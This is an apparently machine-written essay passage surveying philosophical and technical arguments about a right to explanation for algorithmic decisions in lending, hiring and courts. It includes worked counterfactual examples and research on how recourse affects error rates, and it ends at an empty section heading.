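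The simplified rule remains the weakest part of the proposal, because it can mislead people, as it did at Babic and Cohen's invented law school. Vredenburgh accepts that false explanations can be useless or harmful, and lets the requirements vary with the stakes, so people have no right to an explanation of trivial decisions. Fairly abstract explanations may be enough for important benefits, provided that competitors are equally well placed to use them. But a decision-maker must not use an opaque procedure to impose serious harms or allocate entitlements if people have no opportunity to learn how to comply. Vredenburgh counts credit as an entitlement when discussing American law, so a lender might have to give up a network that nobody could summarise accurately.

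In an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Vredenburgh compares a right to explanation with healthcare, which a society should withhold only if providing it would be extremely costly. The article is more cautious about what explanations can achieve. Someone refused a benefit can't use an explanation to overturn the decision if there is no appeals process. And if a society offers very few routes to a good job, it may do better to create more of them than to coach everyone on how to use the existing ones.

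### Planning without knowing what counts

Someone who thinks decisions need justification but not explanation could say that people are owed nothing more than a sufficiently good system. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, tests this with an invented program, GOV-1, which selects candidates for all government jobs from a questionnaire better than any team of people or competing software. Rejected applicants can have a different system reconsider their applications, the government is accountable for mistakes, and the public trusts the program, but nobody knows how it weighs the answers.

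A student who hopes to work for the government then can't tell whether to take an extra maths course, keep her role in the student union or go abroad on an exchange. She also can't judge how much else in her life she would have to give up for this ambition. Vaassen concludes that opacity can undermine people's autonomy even when a system is reliable and fair and they can challenge its decisions. Opacity also reduces their responsibility for the result, since it is hard to blame someone for failing to prepare when she couldn't find out how.

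Much of this information is useful only before the decision. A letter explaining why a job applicant was rejected at 25 comes too late to change what she studied at 19. Vaassen therefore includes hypothetical explanations, such as telling someone that she won't get the job this year if she applies without finishing her degree.

The student needs to know the patterns that hold across many cases. If GOV-1 almost always requires a degree, she should be told. She doesn't need a full account of the software, and a list of which nodes in the network fired would be useless to her. She can also do without minor details, such as whether leaving numbers out of a Twitter handle adds 0.02 per cent to the chances of a few unusual candidates. She should have several realistic options, because the smallest change by the software's measure may not be the easiest for her. Moving house may be easier than finding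 a better-paid job for one person and harder for another.

The GOV-1 case is persuasive because the government is a very large employer and the program controls all its vacancies. If 50 employers used 50 different systems, not knowing how one of them worked would matter much less. Vredenburgh similarly argues that having a variety of credit scoring models reduces the need for personalised explanations.

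Publishing GOV-1's criteria could also make it less reliable. Suppose going on an exchange programme predicts who will be a good civil servant only because curious people tend to choose exchanges. If every ambitious student went on one, GOV-1 would lose a useful signal. Publishing the criteria would then help students plan but make the selection somewhat worse.

### Understanding a decision one can't change

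Catherine Taylor of Arkansas lost a chance at a job with the Red Cross because ChoicePoint, a background-check company, had confused her with a woman in Illinois who had the same name and had faced a drug charge. At least ten other companies also held false information about her, and one had a policy of not correcting errors that people reported. Because she knew about the confusion, she could at least try to clear it up.

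Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to move into her flat after an accident left him unable to speak, walk or look after himself. The landlord's screening tool, CrimSAFE, reported a disqualifying criminal record without giving any details, and the building's manager refused him. Mikhail had never been convicted of a crime. Arroyo learned the reason for the refusal too late to do anything useful with it.

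Philosophers who discuss these cases distinguish practical agency, the ability to act on one's plans and values, from cognitive agency, the ability to make sense of one's own life. Catherine Taylor's claim to information rests largely on practical agency, so its strength depends on whether the information would help her correct the error or limit the damage. Arroyo's claim rests on cognitive agency, so it holds even though she could no longer change anything. It also requires less detail. She would want to know that an automated system had checked her son, counted charges that were later withdrawn, and ignored his present condition.

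The argument for cognitive agency draws on an account of why lying is wrong. The philosopher Thomas Hill argues that even a kind lie can be an affront to someone's autonomy, whether or not it changes what she does, because it interferes with her ability to understand her situation. Withholding important information can also interfere with that ability.

An argument against lying may not extend to keeping quiet, since people aren't generally obliged to tell each other everything relevant to their lives. In Arroyo's case, however, the manager had just denied her something very important because of what her son had supposedly done. When a system is supposed to judge someone's conduct, its output is a sort of accusation, and it seems reasonable to want to know what the accusation is. Someone given a high insurance quote because of their postcode would have a much weaker claim to an explanation.

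### Agreeing to an unpredictable use of data

Kim and Routledge start from informed consent in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*. Someone who applies for a credit card may agree to let a company process her data, but she can't foresee everything a machine-learning system will infer from it. For example, the American retailer Target worked out from a high-school student's online activity that she was pregnant, and sent her coupons for baby clothes before her father knew.

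They argue that a right to a later explanation helps to complete a person's consent to unpredictable uses of her data. In their view, that consent is incomplete unless she has some assurance that she can trust the company, and the company's readiness to explain itself afterwards provides this assurance in a way that nothing else does. The right would cover remedial explanations, for people seeking redress, and updating explanations, for people deciding whether to opt out.

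When Apple launched a credit card with Goldman Sachs in 2019, Jamie Hansson received a limit one-twentieth the size of her husband's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. Customer service blamed the algorithm, and Goldman Sachs said it didn't base decisions on gender. Kim and Routledge think she should have received an explanation she could understand of how the system set her limit, including the specific features it used.

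The claim that only explanations can provide the assurance is doubtful. People might trust a lender because an independent body inspects it, much as they trust paracetamol. Consent also doesn't fit every case, since defendants don't agree to a court's risk assessment. But the trust argument applies to some uses of data that Vredenburgh's argument probably leaves out, such as targeted advertising, where the stakes for any one person are often small.

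In *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK*, Lui, Lamb and Durodola apply the consent argument to borrowers, who they say have grounds to distrust both financial services and algorithms. They also present evidence that the public wants a right to an explanation when lenders refuse credit. This public demand counts a little against Karlan and Kugelberg's denial of the right, though it doesn't establish that lenders owe people an explanation.

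### Being heard and being considered

Courts increasingly use AI to summarise case law, assess defendants and predict verdicts. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, ask why litigants should be able to contest what these systems produce. On a utilitarian view, they should because challenges correct errors. On a dignitarian view, the opportunity to challenge a decision matters because it respects the litigant as a rational, autonomous person, even if the judgment stays the same. Respect also matters on a relational view, but people are understood as social beings whose dignity depends on their relations with others. Metikoš and van Domselaar suggest that a relational approach might protect contestation best, because it would focus on whether explanations work in practice.

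The choice between these views affects what a court should disclose. ADELE, a pilot system that helps Italian and Bulgarian judges analyse cases and predict their outcomes, explains only how it works in general. Brazil's INACIA uses a language model to assess whether a case has legal merit, and it gives reasons for each assessment. A litigant who wants to respond to a system's conclusion about her needs reasons like INACIA's. But a language model could write plausible reasons that had nothing to do with its assessment. A utilitarian might accept this if arguing about those reasons still led judges to better decisions. It is harder to see how it respects the litigant, who would spend her hearing rebutting reasons that did not affect the assessment.

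The dignity argument seems to require that somebody listen to her, though not that she win. A court that sent her a full and accurate explanation but refused to hear her reply would not be treating her as someone who could answer for herself.

Grant and colleagues focus on how a decision-maker treats the person it is deciding about, before it explains anything. They say there is no widely accepted account of why transparent systems are morally preferable to opaque ones, and they propose one based on duties of consideration. These duties are partly epistemic, which suggests they concern what the decision-maker knows or tries to find out about the person, and partly practical, concerning how it acts. Suppose a teacher gives every essay the mark that a reliable machine recommends, without reading any of them. Even if all the marks are right, a student could complain that nobody had considered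 her work, and written comments afterwards wouldn't make up for that.

A lender that relies on an opaque score may be in the same position as this teacher, because it can't tell whether the score properly accounted for an applicant's new job. If so, the lender would have to understand her case well enough to consider it, as well as explain the refusal to her. Grant and colleagues treat a breach of these duties as a strong reason against using an opaque system, so other reasons, such as a large gain in accuracy, could still outweigh it.

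### When the criteria have to be discovered

A recent objection to the self-advocacy argument is also based on accuracy. Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) argue that an explanation helps people advocate for themselves only if it is reliable, so that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, so that somebody independent can check it. These requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where people have to discover the right criteria instead of setting them in advance. A general duty to give detailed explanations would therefore make decisions worse, so the interest in self-advocacy can't justify a general right to them on its own.

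The rule for a tax allowance settles who qualifies, but choosing which first novels to publish is open-ended. An experienced editor may choose well without being able to say how. If she has to give reasons that an outsider can check, she may start to favour books with prizes or previous sales and miss good ones. Cordasco and Véliz find this trade-off between giving checkable reasons and choosing well in human decisions, and a structural counterpart in AI systems.

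This objection is more serious than a complaint about paperwork, because a duty to explain can also harm the people being decided about. If the duty lowered a lender's accuracy from 95 to 94 per cent, the lender would make another 100 mistakes in every 10,000 decisions. Some of the people affected might reasonably reject the duty, and their complaints also count under Vredenburgh's test.

The objection doesn't apply to Josef K.'s case, since a criminal court is supposed to apply existing laws. Cordasco and Véliz accept that decision-makers sometimes owe detailed explanations on grounds of legality, fairness or trust. In other cases, the size of the trade-off is an empirical question. There is little or no trade-off when a readable model does as well as an opaque one, as Rudin's did against COMPAS.

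It can also be hard to know whether an opaque decision is more accurate. Lenders can at least see whether the people they approve repay. Washington had no equally clear measure of good teaching, and a teacher might have wanted to dispute, among other things, what good teaching is. The more open-ended a decision is, the harder it tends to be to check its accuracy. This weakens the objection in some of the cases it is meant to cover.

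Vredenburgh could also reply that high-level rules and free experts are much less than a detailed explanation, and that the lender can keep its complicated model. But if the simplified rules describe that model badly, they fail the reliability requirement. The objection therefore seems to succeed against a right to a detailed explanation of every important decision. It is weaker against a right that varies with the stakes, although even that right will sometimes require choosing between a more accurate system and one that people can follow.

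### Explanations that nobody can act on

Suppose the applicant on 900 euros a month receives an accurate explanation, but the lender hears no appeals, she can't raise her income and no other lender will consider her. The explanation does little to help her plan. But an explanation can be useful even if she can't change the result. If she learns that she is certain to be refused for the next five years, she can stop applying and make other arrangements.

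Accountability and representation also depend on someone acting, but it doesn't have to be the person affected by the decision. A free adviser might collect many letters explaining decisions and find a pattern worth taking to a regulator. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) counts exposing and deterring bias among the benefits of disclosure, and both can help people who never challenge a decision themselves. The dignity of contesting a decision is more personal. An adviser can speak for the person affected, but she gets none of that dignity if nobody will hear either of them.

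A lender's willingness to explain its decisions may earn the trust of customers who never ask for an explanation, but they have little reason to trust it if it won't correct the mistakes its explanations reveal. The duty of consideration concerns how the lender handles an applicant's case, so it doesn't depend on whether she receives an explanation or can act on it.

An explanation can still help the person affected understand a decision, even when she can do nothing about it. The explanation has to be true, because a false one would leave her as badly off as a lie would. A short, honest account of what counted against her would usually be enough.

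## Arguments about the power of those who can read the reasoning

A short, honest account may help an applicant who was refused a loan understand her situation, but the lender's staff may have had a much fuller one all along. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. A lender has some of this power because it has the money, and private access to the reasoning gives it more.

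### What a private formula lets a lender do

Suppose the lender uses a readable credit formula but shows it only to its staff. These decision readers can work out whom the lender will refuse before anyone applies. They can also calculate how many people a stricter cut-off would exclude, and aim their advertising at those who would just pass it. The woman on 900 euros a month can find out whether she qualifies only by applying.

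The staff also choose what to tell her. Her income and her defaults both raised her score, and the staff can mention whichever is less likely to start an argument. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) gives a subtler example. Lenders also set interest rates, so a lender that tells an applicant what would have got her a loan has to choose the rate on that hypothetical loan, and it may choose the most profitable one. If it then advises her to earn more, she may never learn that paying off debts would have qualified her for a cheaper loan.

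A lender may also correct only the mistakes that lose it money. Suppose a software fault deletes defaults from some applicants' files and duplicates them in others. The deletions lead to bad loans, so the staff trace the losses and fix the problem. The duplications make the lender reject people who would have repaid, but the missed income doesn't appear in its accounts, so the staff can overlook this half of the fault without any malice. The applicant has good reason to look for a duplicated default, but she can't see the file.

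If she complains anyway, the lender can search its records and prepare a defence, while she has to rely on whatever it hands over.

A single widely used tool can concentrate this power. Lazar points out that nobody used to be able to influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions without going through legislatures or courts. The head of the company that makes COMPAS could do so by telling engineers to use a different definition of fairness.

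### The autonomy paradox

Making the lender explain itself seems the obvious remedy, but Barocas and colleagues argue that partial explanations give it a new kind of discretion. They have in mind counterfactuals and the short lists of main reasons that American lenders send to people they refuse. Their "autonomy paradox" goes roughly like this:

1. A complete account of the model might overwhelm the applicant, and the lender wants to protect its trade secrets, so it picks a few things to tell her.
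2. To pick helpfully, it has to know what she can change, how hard that would be and how it would affect the rest of her life.
3. The lender doesn't know these things. Her application doesn't mention that she looks after a sick parent or hopes to go back to college.
4. It can guess, and so decide on her behalf what is good for her. Or it can collect data about her health, family and plans, which invades her privacy and so reduces her autonomy in another way.

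A wrong guess can harm the applicant. Suppose a man could qualify for a loan by earning $5,000 more or by staying in his job for another six months. If the lender mentions only income, he may move to a better-paid job, lose his length of service and be refused again.

Barocas and colleagues compare this with hiring a lawyer. Clients give lawyers private information, let them make important decisions and often don't understand their answers, yet few people would call that a loss of autonomy. Unlike a lender, a lawyer has a duty to act in the client's interest, so the main problem may be the lender's loyalties rather than the guessing.

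The lender could instead offer many counterfactuals, or a tool for trying out changes, and let the applicant use what she knows about her own life. But enough results from either would reveal the model, so firms are unlikely to offer them. The paradox therefore depends partly on secrecy. If the lender published a formula with three inputs, the applicant could calculate the effect of any change herself, and nobody would have to guess what she can change. Publishing a model with 500 inputs would help her much less.

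Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, applies a similar argument to governments. She thinks an explanation can increase people's power to get what they want while increasing the state's power over them. If a child-protection algorithm told parents what they must do to get their child back, from keeping appointments to moving house, they could hardly refuse, and they couldn't ask the algorithm why moving would make the child safer. A human caseworker can make intrusive demands too, but parents can at least argue with her.

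The parents are still better off knowing the conditions, and Pamuk accepts that correct counterfactuals increase what people can achieve. The state could already take the child, and the advice also gives it a say in how the parents live while they try to get the child back.

### When nobody can read the model

If the lender uses a large neural network, its own staff can't read the reasoning either. United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* describes a new kind of power that arises when regulators, judges and engineers are all unable to explain an important decision fully. Somebody still has to exercise that power by deciding what a score means for the applicant. With a readable formula, anyone who has a copy can check what the staff say about the score. With a network, people need access to the system and the skill to test it, and everyone else has to take the interpreter's word. (A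 company that runs a language model may also see reasoning text that it hides from users.)

An interpreter who builds a simpler model of a system has to decide which parts to copy closely. Pamuk notes that government officials often don't understand the systems they use and hire outside experts to explain them, in many cases from the firm that built the system. That firm then interprets its own product for the government and the public.

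Pamuk's example is "Catch and Revoke", a policy the US State Department announced in March 2025 of using an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups. In the first month and a half, 1,400 visa revocations were reported, and the students didn't see the evidence against them. Suppose an analyst ran LIME or SHAP on the tool and found that verses from the Quran weighed heavily. The tool might be treating religion as a sign of terrorism, or something about the context might explain the result. The breakdown wouldn't show which, so much would depend on what the analyst told the public. Pamuk would rather ask how the developers defined a terrorist sympathiser, whose posts they trained the tool on, and how many wrongful revocations they were prepared to accept. Officials can answer those questions without being able to read the model.

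People who act on the output may have less freedom than their position suggests. *Escaping the “Interpreter’s Trap”* summarises a 2026 article in *AI & Society* about judges who use COMPAS. A judge who follows a high score can say she relied on scientific evidence. If she departs from it and the defendant reoffends, she has to defend the decision as her own. A post-hoc explanation can make this worse by supplying a convenient reason, such as "prior arrests", that she can cite without understanding the score.

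The article is a conceptual case study, so it proposes a mechanism without measuring how often judges give in to the pressure. If the article is right, much of the judge's power passes to the people who design the score and the explanation, though she remains formally responsible. The article recommends readable models and a practical right to contest their output. A court could also require judges to justify following the score as fully as they would justify rejecting it.

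### Who gets the blame

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues worry that explanations will protect developers in a similar way (*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, 2022). People blame others partly for the reasons they act on, so a system that seems to give reasons can seem to be at fault. Counterfactual advice can also suggest that the person the decision was about controlled the result. A company that wants to avoid responsibility could encourage both impressions.

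Lima and colleagues cite research in which people blamed AI systems for bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. That finding shows people are willing to blame software, but it does not establish Lima and colleagues' claims that an explanation makes people blame the software more or makes them blame the defendant.

Some shift in responsibility to the people affected may also be fair, since those who know the rules in advance can prepare for them, as Vaassen argued. The shift is unfair when they had no real control. Telling a man with no assets that he was refused a loan for lack of collateral gives him little he can act on, but it may make the refusal look like his own failure. Advising an applicant to earn 100 euros more a month also treats the income requirement as given, though it may be unreasonable.

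### What the community has to be able to see

Lazar's main argument concerns everyone who lives under a system, including people it never judges. He holds that good results are usually not enough to make power permissible. The powerful must also use their power in the right way (procedural legitimacy) and have the right to use it (proper authority). Both depend on publicity, meaning that a reasonably competent member of the community must be able to find out whether the powerful meet these conditions.

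Lazar gives several reasons for the publicity requirement. People can't hold officials to standards if they can't tell whether the officials are following them. They don't stand as equals with the powerful if they can't tell whether the powerful treat them as equals. And authorising someone to act in secret is like consenting to something without knowing what it is. He imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables by a secret computerised draw and keeps no record. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up litter he didn't drop. Nobody can establish that she is a constable, so it is doubtful that her order gives him any reason to obey.

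This is a reply to those who would accept a justification in place of an explanation. Even if a wise dictator could justify every result, citizens would still have reason to object to the dictatorship. Lazar treats medicine as a special case, partly for the reasons that set paracetamol apart from a credit score. He adds that patients usually share an interest with their doctors, but people often don't share one with the organisations that predict their behaviour.

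The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, whom Pamuk cites alongside Lazar, reaches a similar conclusion from public reason. Maclure argues that organisations that automate decisions affecting people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities should have a legal duty to show that they can explain and justify those decisions. Maclure also rejects the excuse that human minds are opaque too. That excuse compares a neural network with a single brain, but people in institutions don't reason alone. Colleagues and higher courts check a judge's reasons, for example.

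Da Silva, writing about medical AI, replies that public reason requires, at most, that a society give reasons for permitting a system. A regulator could supply those reasons from performance tests, even if nobody could explain a particular output. This argument seems right for many medical tools, but less so for lending, where performance records leave out the people the lender refused.

Neither argument clearly requires a lender to tell an applicant anything. Lazar says the powerful owe explanations primarily to the political community. In his view, its representatives can receive the explanation, as when a military explains its use of AI to an oversight committee in a secure room, and the powerful need only be able to explain a decision if asked. A lender could presumably also meet Maclure's duty to show a capacity for explanation by showing it to a regulator instead of the applicant.

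But Lazar's account of procedural legitimacy includes due process, so someone facing an adverse decision should be able to see the evidence and reasons for it and mount a defence. A defendant could therefore demand an explanation as part of a fair procedure. A loan applicant is in a weaker position. Lazar says that ordinary companies exercise power only because the community allows it, and that the full procedural standards may not apply to them. Her claim would have to rest on something like Vredenburgh's argument, which Lazar regards as complementary to his own.

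Pamuk thinks Lazar's standards miss some of what the public needs to know. The British grading algorithm of 2020 had proper authorisation, followed rules and broke no discrimination law. Nearly 40 per cent of students still got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. People objected because the education system was favouring private schools yet again. Lazar could answer that the grades lacked a substantive justification, which he also requires. But the public could see that only because it knew how the grades affected different schools, which inspecting the procedure alone might not have shown.

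### Whether disclosure would remove the power

If the lender published its formula, applicants could predict their results, spot false defaults and compare their cases. But the lender would still set the cut-off, and the woman on 900 euros would still need the money. The lender could also ignore her complaint unless a law prevented this.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a screening tool scores the risk to children reported to the child-welfare service, and staff use the score in deciding whether to investigate a family. The county published much of its data and methods, and commissioned outside evaluations. Pamuk argues that this openness mostly helped academics, who then disagreed about whether the tool was biased. County officials did not publicly justify their choices to the families the tool affected most. The openness made criticism possible, but it gave those families little power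 over the tool.

The British students had more success. The government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results close to past averages, so people could connect the lower grades to those choices. Protests followed, and the head of the exam regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned. There were many students, they all received their grades at once, and many had parents who could pressure the government, whereas families under investigation for neglect are scattered and often poor. Two cases can't prove much, but they suggest that disclosure helps most where people already have some way to apply pressure.

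Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, make a similar point about European data protection law. People have long had the right to ask organisations for the data held on them, but such requests take so much time and persistence that mainly journalists and insiders use them effectively. A single request also can't expose a pattern of bias, just as one defendant couldn't expose the racist judge. Edwards and Veale warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right to explanation becomes like online consent, where people click to accept privacy policies they haven't read and the click mainly protects the company.

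Power also affects which explanations exist. In *Making Power Explicable in AI*, Jin, Zheng and Hamarneh (2025) draw on their work with neurosurgeons. Researchers often explain an image classifier's decision by colouring the parts of the picture that mattered most. This works well enough for a photograph of a bee, but the surgeons found it baffling on brain scans, and one called the colours "just pretty". About a third of the papers in one review judged explanations by whether they seemed plausible, yet one of the surgeons was satisfied with the explanation of a prediction that turned out to be wrong.

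When 35 neurosurgeons graded tumours, seeing the model's predictions raised their accuracy to its level, and adding explanations raised it no further. Jin and colleagues conclude that explanations should show when a model is likely to be wrong, and that researchers have pursued other goals because technical people have more power than users. Their cases show who benefits but don't establish that power is the cause, since researchers might choose bee photographs and plausibility scores simply because these are easy to work with. Jin and colleagues would probably reply that power works by making some choices easy, but that reply makes their diagnosis hard to test.

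Opacity therefore seems to add to a power that mostly existed before it, by making it harder to find errors and easier to make excuses. Removing it wouldn't remove every harm. *Hidden risks* argues that even if every system were fully transparent, AI would still increase the risk of hermeneutic harm, which people suffer when they can't make sense of or come to terms with something bad that happened to them.

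### Auditors and advocates

If individuals can't do much with an explanation, someone else could use it for them. Vredenburgh's free experts are one possibility. *Why explainable AI needs such a thing as Society* (2022), from HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, proposes a "public advocate", such as a campaign group or a doctors' association, as a separate audience for explanations. An advocate would receive information about the system in general as well as individual cases, and would have more expertise and bargaining power than one affected person. It could also deal with harms that are trivial for each individual but serious in total, such as recommendations that help extremist groups grow. Edwards and Veale favour both impact assessments before a system is deployed and agencies that act for users.

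These bodies also interpret the reasoning for other people, and the disagreement over Allegheny's tool shows how much depends on their judgment. The tool's designers reported that it reduced racial bias, and a commissioned evaluation found no significant racial bias. Another group of researchers found racial disparities in the tool's predictions, and found that screening staff had reduced those disparities because they mistrusted the tool. An auditor has to decide what counts as bias, and a family who can't follow the statistics has to trust somebody's decision. Pamuk calls such experts unaccountable intermediaries and thinks their interests are unlikely to match the public's.

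The lawyer comparison suggests a partial answer. Clients depend on lawyers too, but lawyers owe them loyalty, and clients can usually switch lawyers. Auditors would be less worrying if the developer didn't choose or pay them, they published their methods, and rival auditors could repeat their work. Pamuk also wants officials to defend a system's goals, errors and effects in public hearings, in terms that ordinary people can argue with. She admits that this depends on an engaged public and on officials who face consequences. Even so, it is reasonable to expect a family to have a view on how many needless investigations a county should accept to find one more child in danger, whereas few families could check a SHAP calculation.

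### What transparency does to expert judgement

More scrutiny isn't always better, however. Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* starts from the philosopher Onora O'Neill's observation that people may become evasive when they know their words will become public. For example, a head teacher who expects parents to read a reference may write something bland.

Nguyen thinks the damage can extend from what experts say to what they do. People without their training often can't understand their reasons, so experts who have to justify everything to outsiders may start to choose only what they can justify in that way. The same pressure can make members of a community give up what they learned from experience, because their reasons can be hard to explain to anyone who doesn't share their background. Nguyen accepts that transparency roots out corruption. In the abstract of a talk for the University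 of Toronto's *SRI Seminar Series*, he describes trust and transparency as both necessary but in tension, with only painful compromises available.

His argument resembles Cordasco and Véliz's point about the editor who can't say why a first novel is good, but it applies to auditors and public advocates as well as to decision subjects. It gives a lender little reason to keep a credit formula secret, since a formula works the same way whether or not it is published. But the people who work with a system may act differently if they have to explain themselves in public. If the researchers who found disparities in Allegheny are right, the screening staff made the tool's results fairer by disagreeing with some of its scores. Some of them may have noticed things about a family that were hard to put into a report. If the county had made them defend every disagreement in public, they might have disagreed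 less often. Experienced colleagues could review those decisions privately instead, but the families would then have to trust the colleagues.

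## What a person can do with a stated reason: change the next decision or contest the last one

Most people who lose out in an automated decision have no auditor or public advocate to help them. At best they get a sentence or two about the reasons. Huang and Grote note that counterfactual explanations are now the standard way to write those sentences in machine learning. An applicant who wants to qualify next time usually needs a different explanation from one who thinks the refusal was a mistake, though part of the counterfactual's appeal is that it seems to suit both.

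### How a program finds the smallest change

Wachter and colleagues treat the search for a counterfactual as a minimisation problem. Starting from an applicant's details x, the program looks for altered details x′ that solve

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- f(x′) is the model's score for the altered application.
- y′ is the score the applicant needed.
- d(x, x′) is the distance between the real and the altered application, a measure of how much would have to change.
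- λ sets how heavily the program penalises missing the required score. The program keeps raising it until the altered application scores close enough to y′.

The program also needs a way to compare a change in income with a change in, say, years of employment. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where the sum runs over every feature k. MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, the typical gap between one person's value for that feature and the middle value. A raise of 5,000 therefore counts as a small change where incomes vary widely and a large one where everybody earns about the same. Adding up absolute differences, instead of squaring them, also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

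The choice of distance matters a lot. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, undergraduate grade average and entrance exam score, then looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distances, the changes included fractional races and, for one student, a grade average of 8.4, about twice the usual maximum. With the weighted distance, and with race restricted to its two recorded values, the results made sense. One black student would have had an average prediction if she had scored 33.5 on the exam instead of 28 and had been white.

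In one set of examples, the same network scored every student, but the counterfactuals changed race only for the black students. A counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that race affected the prediction, but one that leaves race alone doesn't show that race was irrelevant.

### One refusal with several explanations

Suppose a lender uses this invented formula and approves anyone who scores 0 or more:

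score = 0.05 × income in thousands − 0.8 × missed payments + 0.3 × years in job − 0.9 if living in district P − 1.6

An applicant earns 40,000, has missed one payment, has been in her job for two years and lives in district P. Her score is 2.0 − 0.8 + 0.6 − 0.9 − 1.6 = −0.7, so the lender refuses her. Any one of three changes would have reversed the decision.

| Change | New score | Use for planning | Use for a complaint |
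|---|---|---|---|
| Earning 14,000 more | 0.0 | Good, if she can find better-paid work | Little, unless the lender recorded her income wrongly |
| No missed payment | 0.1 | Limited, since she can only avoid missing another | Good, if she never missed one |
| Living outside district P | 0.2 | Poor, since moving is a drastic step | Good, if lenders shouldn't consider where people live |

Which change counts as smallest depends on the other applicants, because each change is divided by the typical spread among them. If that spread is 10,000 for income and one for missed payments, a raise of 14,000 has a distance of 1.4 and the missed payment a distance of 1. If incomes vary twice as much, the raise has a distance of 0.7 and becomes the smaller change. These distances don't measure how hard it would be for this applicant to earn more, or whether she really missed a payment. The lender can also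 pick whichever statement suits it.

### When advice leads to a loan

Advice helps an applicant only if it concerns something she can change. She can't become younger or go back and make a payment she missed.

She also has to be able to change one thing without worsening another, unlike the man in Barocas and colleagues' example who lost his length of service by moving to a better-paid job. Huang and Grote report an objection by Karimi and colleagues that counterfactuals describe what would have to be different but not how to bring it about. Under the invented formula, a new job at 54,000 would leave the applicant at −0.6, and she would need one that paid 66,000. If she stayed in her current job for another year, a raise of 8,000 would be enough. Karimi and colleagues would therefore have software use a model of how the features affect each other to find the action that requires the least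 effort, instead of the smallest change to the application that would reverse the decision.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave out such causal models, partly because they are hard to build and explain. They also point out that people can use counterfactuals to check their records for mistakes, and mistakes in different entries are largely independent. For example, a clerk who enters the wrong income doesn't also change the recorded length of service. Counterfactuals without a causal model are therefore better suited to contesting errors in the data than to planning how to get a different decision next time.

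The smallest change by the software's measure also may not be the easiest one for the applicant, as Vaassen pointed out. With a fixed cut-off, an improvement that falls slightly short doesn't change the decision. If she gets a raise of 12,000, her score is −0.1 and she still doesn't get the loan.

Finally, the rule has to stay the same until she reapplies. If she spends a year working towards 54,000 in the same job, her score rises to 0.3. But if the lender has raised its cut-off to 0.5, it will refuse her even though she followed its advice. A lender could promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, but it would then bear the risk that economic conditions change.

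### Real improvement and gaming

Advice can also get someone a loan without making her more likely to repay it. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) distinguishes two extreme cases. In the compliant case, a person who changes her details becomes as likely to repay as others who already had those details. In the defiant case, her details change but her chance of repaying doesn't. The paper illustrates the defiant case with software that diagnoses Covid from symptoms. A patient who takes cough drops may get a different diagnosis, but she is just as likely to be infected.

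This can happen without anyone intending it, although people often call it gaming. If the applicant moves out of district P because the lender told her it would help, she has followed its advice in good faith but is probably no more likely to repay a loan. Fokkema and colleagues avoid the term "gaming" for this reason.

The paper's main result is that recourse can increase the share of wrong decisions even when people really improve. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 10 per cent chance of repaying, and the lender approves anyone with a chance of at least 50 per cent. If it refuses all 100, it makes about 10 mistakes, the people who would have repaid. Suppose instead that they all make the smallest change that gets them approved. If the improvement is real, each has a 50 per cent chance of repaying, so about 50 default and the lender makes about 50 mistakes. If their chances haven't changed,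 it makes about 90.

Advising people to make the smallest change that would reverse a decision can increase a model's errors, because it moves everyone who follows the advice to the cut-off, where people are hardest to predict. Fokkema and colleagues prove that if the model was already as accurate as its data allowed, errors rise whether or not people really improve. In a worked example with two overlapping groups of people, the error rate rises from about 10 per cent to 31 per cent if they really improve, and to 50 per cent if they don't.

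More errors don't make everyone worse off. In the example with real improvement, about 50 people repay loans, whereas only 10 of the original 100 would have. A lender whose cut-off reflects its costs should also roughly break even on people who only just qualify. The people who suffer most are those who take a loan on the lender's advice and then default. Fewer would default if the lender advised changes that took applicants well past the cut-off, though these would usually be harder to make. Fokkema and colleagues note that some newer methods go beyond the cut-off but don't check whether the person's chances improve enough.

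They also ran experiments on three real datasets. They could not observe how people would have fared after following the advice, so they estimated this with a separate model and assumed that improvements were real. Errors rose in most cases on two of the datasets, and the results on the third were too noisy to be conclusive. On census data, advice from Wachter and colleagues' method raised the error rate of a simple linear model from 21 to 30 per cent, but lowered that of gradient-boosted trees, another type of model, from 15 to 5 per cent. Fokkema and colleagues suggest that such exceptions may occur when a model does little better than guessing among the people it rejects.

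A lender that expects people to follow its advice also has a reason to raise the cut-off. Suppose everyone who falls short by 0.7 or less will improve enough to reach the cut-off. If the lender raises it from 0 to 0.7, people who scored between 0 and 0.7 have to improve to get loans they would have got anyway. The applicant at −0.7 is now 1.4 short, which is too far to make up. The loans go to the same people who would have got them if the cut-off had stayed at 0 and nobody had improved. The lender at least gets safer borrowers if the improvements are real, but otherwise recourse only creates work for applicants.

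Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse isn't fit for wide use unless it is beneficial nearly all the time. This standard is very demanding and is based only on accuracy. An applicant may value knowing how to qualify even if the lender's predictions get somewhat worse. But their results undermine the common assumption that advice that helps one applicant must also be good for applicants in general.

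### Advice that doesn't harm the person who follows it

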